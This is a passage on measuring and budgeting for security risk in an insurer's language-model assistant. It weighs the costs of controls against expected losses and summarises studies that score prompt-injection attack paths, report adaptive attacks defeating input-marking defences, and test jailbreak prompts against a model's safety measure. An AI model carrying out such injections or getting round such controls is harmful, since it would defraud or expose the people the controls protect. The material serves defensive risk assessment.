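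Refund approval and retrieval permissions together cost $90,000 a year and prevent $244,000 of expected loss. The residual risk is $186,000, of which $120,000 comes from disclosure. The insurer could remove medical files from the store, buy insurance against a leak or accept the risk. Under the Exchange's procedure, the insurer has done enough when it can accept, transfer or avoid all the remaining risk.

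Document vetting saves slightly less than it costs. It would break even if poisoning cost the insurer $400,000 once in eight years instead of once in ten, and nobody can tell those two frequencies apart. The calculation also counts only the poisoning that vetting stops, although a person checking uploads would also find some hidden instructions. If vetting prevented a third of the $16,000 injection loss that remains after refund approval, its total saving would be about $25,300, just above its cost. Query limits might also save more than they cost once the insurer counts the bills they prevent when someone floods the service with requests. When the mapping links a control to several threats, the calculation should include the savings from each.

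Averages also don't show how uneven the losses are. In most years the insurer would have no leak, but in a bad year it would lose $1.5 million. If leaks happen at random, the chance of at least one in five years is about 63% without the permissions and about 33% with them, assuming the permissions make leaks rarer and not just smaller. A small firm that couldn't survive a $1.5 million loss may sensibly pay more for protection than the average saving would justify.

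### Changing the assumptions

The frequency of leaks is the least reliable estimate in the table and has the most influence on the total. If leaks happen once in 50 years instead of once in 5, the expected loss falls from $300,000 to $30,000. Retrieval permissions would then save only $18,000 a year and would no longer be worth their $60,000 cost.

The insurer can turn this around and calculate the frequency at which a control breaks even. For retrieval permissions, it is the yearly cost divided by the loss that they prevent per leak:

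60,000 ÷ (0.6 × 1,500,000) = 0.067 leaks a year, or one in 15 years

The managers only have to agree on whether to expect a leak more often than once every 15 years, not on an exact frequency. Refund approval breaks even at just under two successful injections a year, so it would still save more than it costs if the estimate of four were twice the true figure.

The insurer also can't add together the reductions from controls against the same threat. Suppose one control cuts injection losses by 60% and another cuts them by 50%. Adding the two would give an impossible 110%. If the controls work independently, 40% of the loss gets past the first and half of that gets past the second, so the combined reduction is 80%. But an attacker who can defeat one control may be able to defeat the other in the same way. If everything that gets past the first also gets past the second, the combined reduction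 is only 60%.

With a yearly injection loss of $80,000, the second control is therefore worth between nothing and $16,000. Two filters that look for similar wording would be near the low end, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could get past several filters combined. A filter and a human approver fail for different reasons, so they should come closer to 80%, though approvers may read less carefully because they trust the filter.

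### Scoring whole attack paths

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, published in March 2026, avoids money altogether. It adapts the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A standard CVSS score describes a single flaw and combines how easy it is to exploit with how much damage it would do. An attack on an assistant usually takes several steps, so this framework scores the whole route:

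1. Choose the outcomes to prevent. For the healthcare assistant in the case study, these are interference with treatment, leaks of patients' records and loss of access to them.
2. Draw a tree of the ways to reach each outcome. Separate the footholds that an attacker needs first, such as a stolen login, from the attack itself.
3. Give each step an exploitability score, *E*, taken from a similar published flaw.
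4. Where the attacker can choose between steps, use the highest *E*, because the attacker will take the easiest. Where the attacker needs every step, use the lowest, because the hardest step limits the whole attack.
5. Add the damage once, at the end of the path.

CVSS calculates exploitability as

*E* = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors measure how close the attacker must get to the system (AV), how complicated the attack is (AC), what access rights it requires (PR) and whether a legitimate user has to do something, such as click a link (UI). Adding the damage only at the end avoids counting it at every step. The same stolen login can also appear in the trees for treatment and records, with the same *E* but different damage.

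For prompt injection, the case study lists five ways an attacker can gain control of what reaches the model. Hijacking a computer is the easiest, with an *E* of 3.89, and stealing an access key is the hardest, at 2.07. The injection also has an *E* of 3.89, so the path through the hijacked computer does too. Adding 3.60 for interference with treatment gives a score of 7.5 after rounding up.

The framework then models each control as a change to one or more of the four factors and recalculates the score. Cost is a rating from 1 (very low) to 4 (high).

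| Controls against prompt injection | *E* of the path | Final score | Cost rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and mark the text the model reads | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in, and require approval for important actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting only one way in has a limited effect because the attacker can use another. The trees make this easy to see, unlike a flat list of threats. They also show steps shared by several attacks, where one control can block them all.

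The scores are less useful than the trees, because 13 of the 15 attack paths in the case study have the same score of 7.5 before any controls, which hardly helps a hospital decide which path to treat first. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar problem with single attacks. They had three language models rate 56 attacks under CVSS and three other scoring systems, checked the reasoning themselves, and found that the scores varied little across attacks.

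*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* proposes scoring whole paths partly in response to that finding. It attributes the clustering at 7.5 to its choice of serious, remotely reachable attacks and to the few values that CVSS allows. It recommends looking at how much a control lowers the score. This is reasonable, but the size of each drop depends on the assumptions about the control built into the framework.

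Some of those assumptions are doubtful. Marking and cleaning the text lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.9 because the framework assumes that these measures make an attack complicated, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences of this kind. The framework also assumes that all five ways in begin with the attacker getting control of a user's access to the model. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page that the assistant later reads doesn't need any of them.

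Approval by a person doesn't change the score once the hospital has protected all five ways in. CVSS treats approval only as a requirement that a user take part in the attack, like having to click a link. Logging and alerts don't change the score either, because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* acknowledges that they reduce losses and treats them as an extra. An insurer that chose controls by score alone would undervalue refund approval, even though approval prevents most of its injection losses in the example above.

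The insurer could combine the two methods, using an attack tree to find the steps that different attacks share and monetary estimates to decide how much to spend on defending against those steps.

### Are such numbers worth having?

These estimates are easy to criticise. Few organisations have used language models for long enough to know how often someone will trick an assistant into paying refunds. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's frequency may be a poor guide to next year's. A manager who sees a total of $430,000 in a report may forget that it comes from eight guesses.

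Small errors grow when an analyst multiplies estimates together. If an estimate is the product of four factors and each is 6% too low, the result is 22% too low. Errors in security estimates can be much larger. If the insurer's estimates of how often leaks happen and how much each one costs are both three times too high, its expected loss is nine times too high.

Rating risks in words or on simple scales looks less ambitious. Microsoft offers organisations a starting table for machine learning systems that rates extraction as high likelihood and low impact, and poisoning as low likelihood and high impact. It suggests that they fill in their own version with security and machine learning staff. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, rate the risks to the healthcare assistant from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two. They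 base likelihood on the most plausible attack path, considering how much technical skill and knowledge of the hospital's procedures it requires.

However, these ratings are guesses too. Rating poisoning "low" rests on no more evidence than estimating one loss in ten years, and it is harder to prove wrong. Multiplying ratings can also give very different risks the same score. If likelihood and harm are each rated from 1 to 5, an almost certain attack that does negligible harm and a rare one that threatens patients' lives both score 5. Neither method can show whether retrieval permissions are worth $60,000.

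The insurer has to decide whether to spend that $60,000 in any case. If it refuses because of the cost, it is implicitly assuming that a leak would happen less than once in 15 years, that it would cost less than $1.5 million, or that the permissions would prevent less than 60% of the loss. Writing these estimates down lets a colleague challenge them.

Estimates can also draw on more than one person's instinct. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends starting from historical frequencies and incident reports, then having specialists review the result. The paper is about harm people could do with AI, but its method also suits attacks on AI systems. To test the reviews, the researchers secretly falsified some estimates before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to three of the false figures. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one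 expert, and noticing a wrong number is easier than supplying the right one.

Language models can produce estimates quickly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared models' estimates with those of human experts for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but the differences carried through to the total risk, which the models may have underestimated. The models were also inconsistent, sometimes estimating that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers less than one able to do only an easier task. The experts may be wrong too, so agreement with them doesn't establish that the models' estimates are accurate.

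The numbers are useful for large decisions and nearly worthless for small ones. They can show that refund approval is a good purchase even if the insurer's estimate of how often injection happens is 50% too high, but not whether document vetting, with an estimated loss of $5,000, is a bad one. A range makes this uncertainty clearer than a single figure. If the insurer thinks that leaks happen between once in two years and once in 50, retrieval permissions save between $18,000 and $450,000 a year. That range includes the $60,000 cost, so the insurer should try to learn more before relying on the result. For instance, a few employees could spend a day trying to get restricted files out of the assistant.

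### Revising the estimates

FAIR separates the frequency of losses into how often attackers try and the share of attempts that succeed. This is useable with data from two sources, since logs record attempts and tests measure the success rate. The insurer's four injection losses a year might come from 40 attempts with a 10% success rate. If its supplier releases a better model and new tests put the rate at 5%, the insurer should expect two losses a year, or $40,000. Refund approval would then save $32,000 and barely cover its cost.

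Real fraudsters may be less skilled or more patient than testers, so the success rate in a test can't be taken as theirs. It is safer to run the same adaptive attacks with and without a control, then apply the proportional change in success rate to the insurer's own losses.

A safety measure can reduce risk less than expected. Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, tried 100 jailbreak prompts on the open model Mistral Small 3.1. Turning on an official safety measure cut harmful answers from 78% of the applicable prompts to 70%, a relative reduction of about 10%. With so few prompts, some of that reduction may be due to chance. An insurer that had assumed a 50% reduction from such a measure would have to recalculate its savings.

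The insurer can test its approvers in the same way, by mixing fake refund requests in with the real ones and counting how many they approve. If they approved four in ten, the reduction would be about 60% rather than 80%. Approval would then save $48,000 a year, which is still more than it costs.

Real incidents should change the estimates as well, but one year without an incident should not change them much. A simple method is to treat the original guess as past records, so the insurer's guess of one leak in five years counts as five years of records with one leak. After two more years, the estimate becomes one in seven if there was no leak and two in seven if there was one. It would take ten years without a leak to bring the estimate down to one in 15, the point at which retrieval permissions no longer save more than they cost.

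Those calculations assume that the insurer has no permissions in place. Once it does, a quiet year is weaker evidence that leaks would be rare without them, because the permissions should prevent most leaks. If they prevent 60%, each quiet year counts as only 0.4 of a year, and the insurer would need 25 of them. Without this correction, the insurer might conclude that leaks are rare and remove the permissions that were preventing them.

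The insurer can learn only from incidents that it notices and understands, so it needs the usage logs that the OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends. It should also count failed attempts, since they show how often people are trying.

### When to repeat the assessment

Microsoft suggests repeating its assessment annually or bi-annually, and the OWASP AI Exchange recommends doing so regularly and whenever changes warrant it. To decide which changes matter, the insurer can use Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definition of a deployment, which covers its model, the way the software builds prompts, the data it can reach, its tools, the authority people have given it and human oversight. They argue in their survey that risk belongs to the whole deployment. The same model can be fairly safe in one deployment and dangerous in another, so a change to any of these parts is a reason to review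 the numbers.

| Event | Estimate to revise |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | How often injection succeeds |
| The software starts adding customers' emails to the prompt | How often attackers get a chance to inject instructions |
| The insurer adds a shared folder to the store | Frequency and cost of disclosure; frequency of poisoning |
| The assistant may pay refunds of $5,000 instead of $500 | Cost of each injection; attackers' motive |
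| Approvers have twice as many requests to check | Share of false refunds that approval stops |
| Another insurer reports a leak from a similar assistant | Frequency of disclosure |
| A test or an incident defeats a control | That control's effect, and the effect of any control that works the same way |

Most of these changes look like ordinary business decisions, and the people who make them may not think of security. The OWASP AI Exchange's *1. General controls* makes the organisation's security programme responsible for AI risks, but the security team can't revise an estimate if nobody tells them the refund limit has gone up. The insurer could require a new estimate before anyone gives the assistant another tool, a new source of documents or a higher spending limit.
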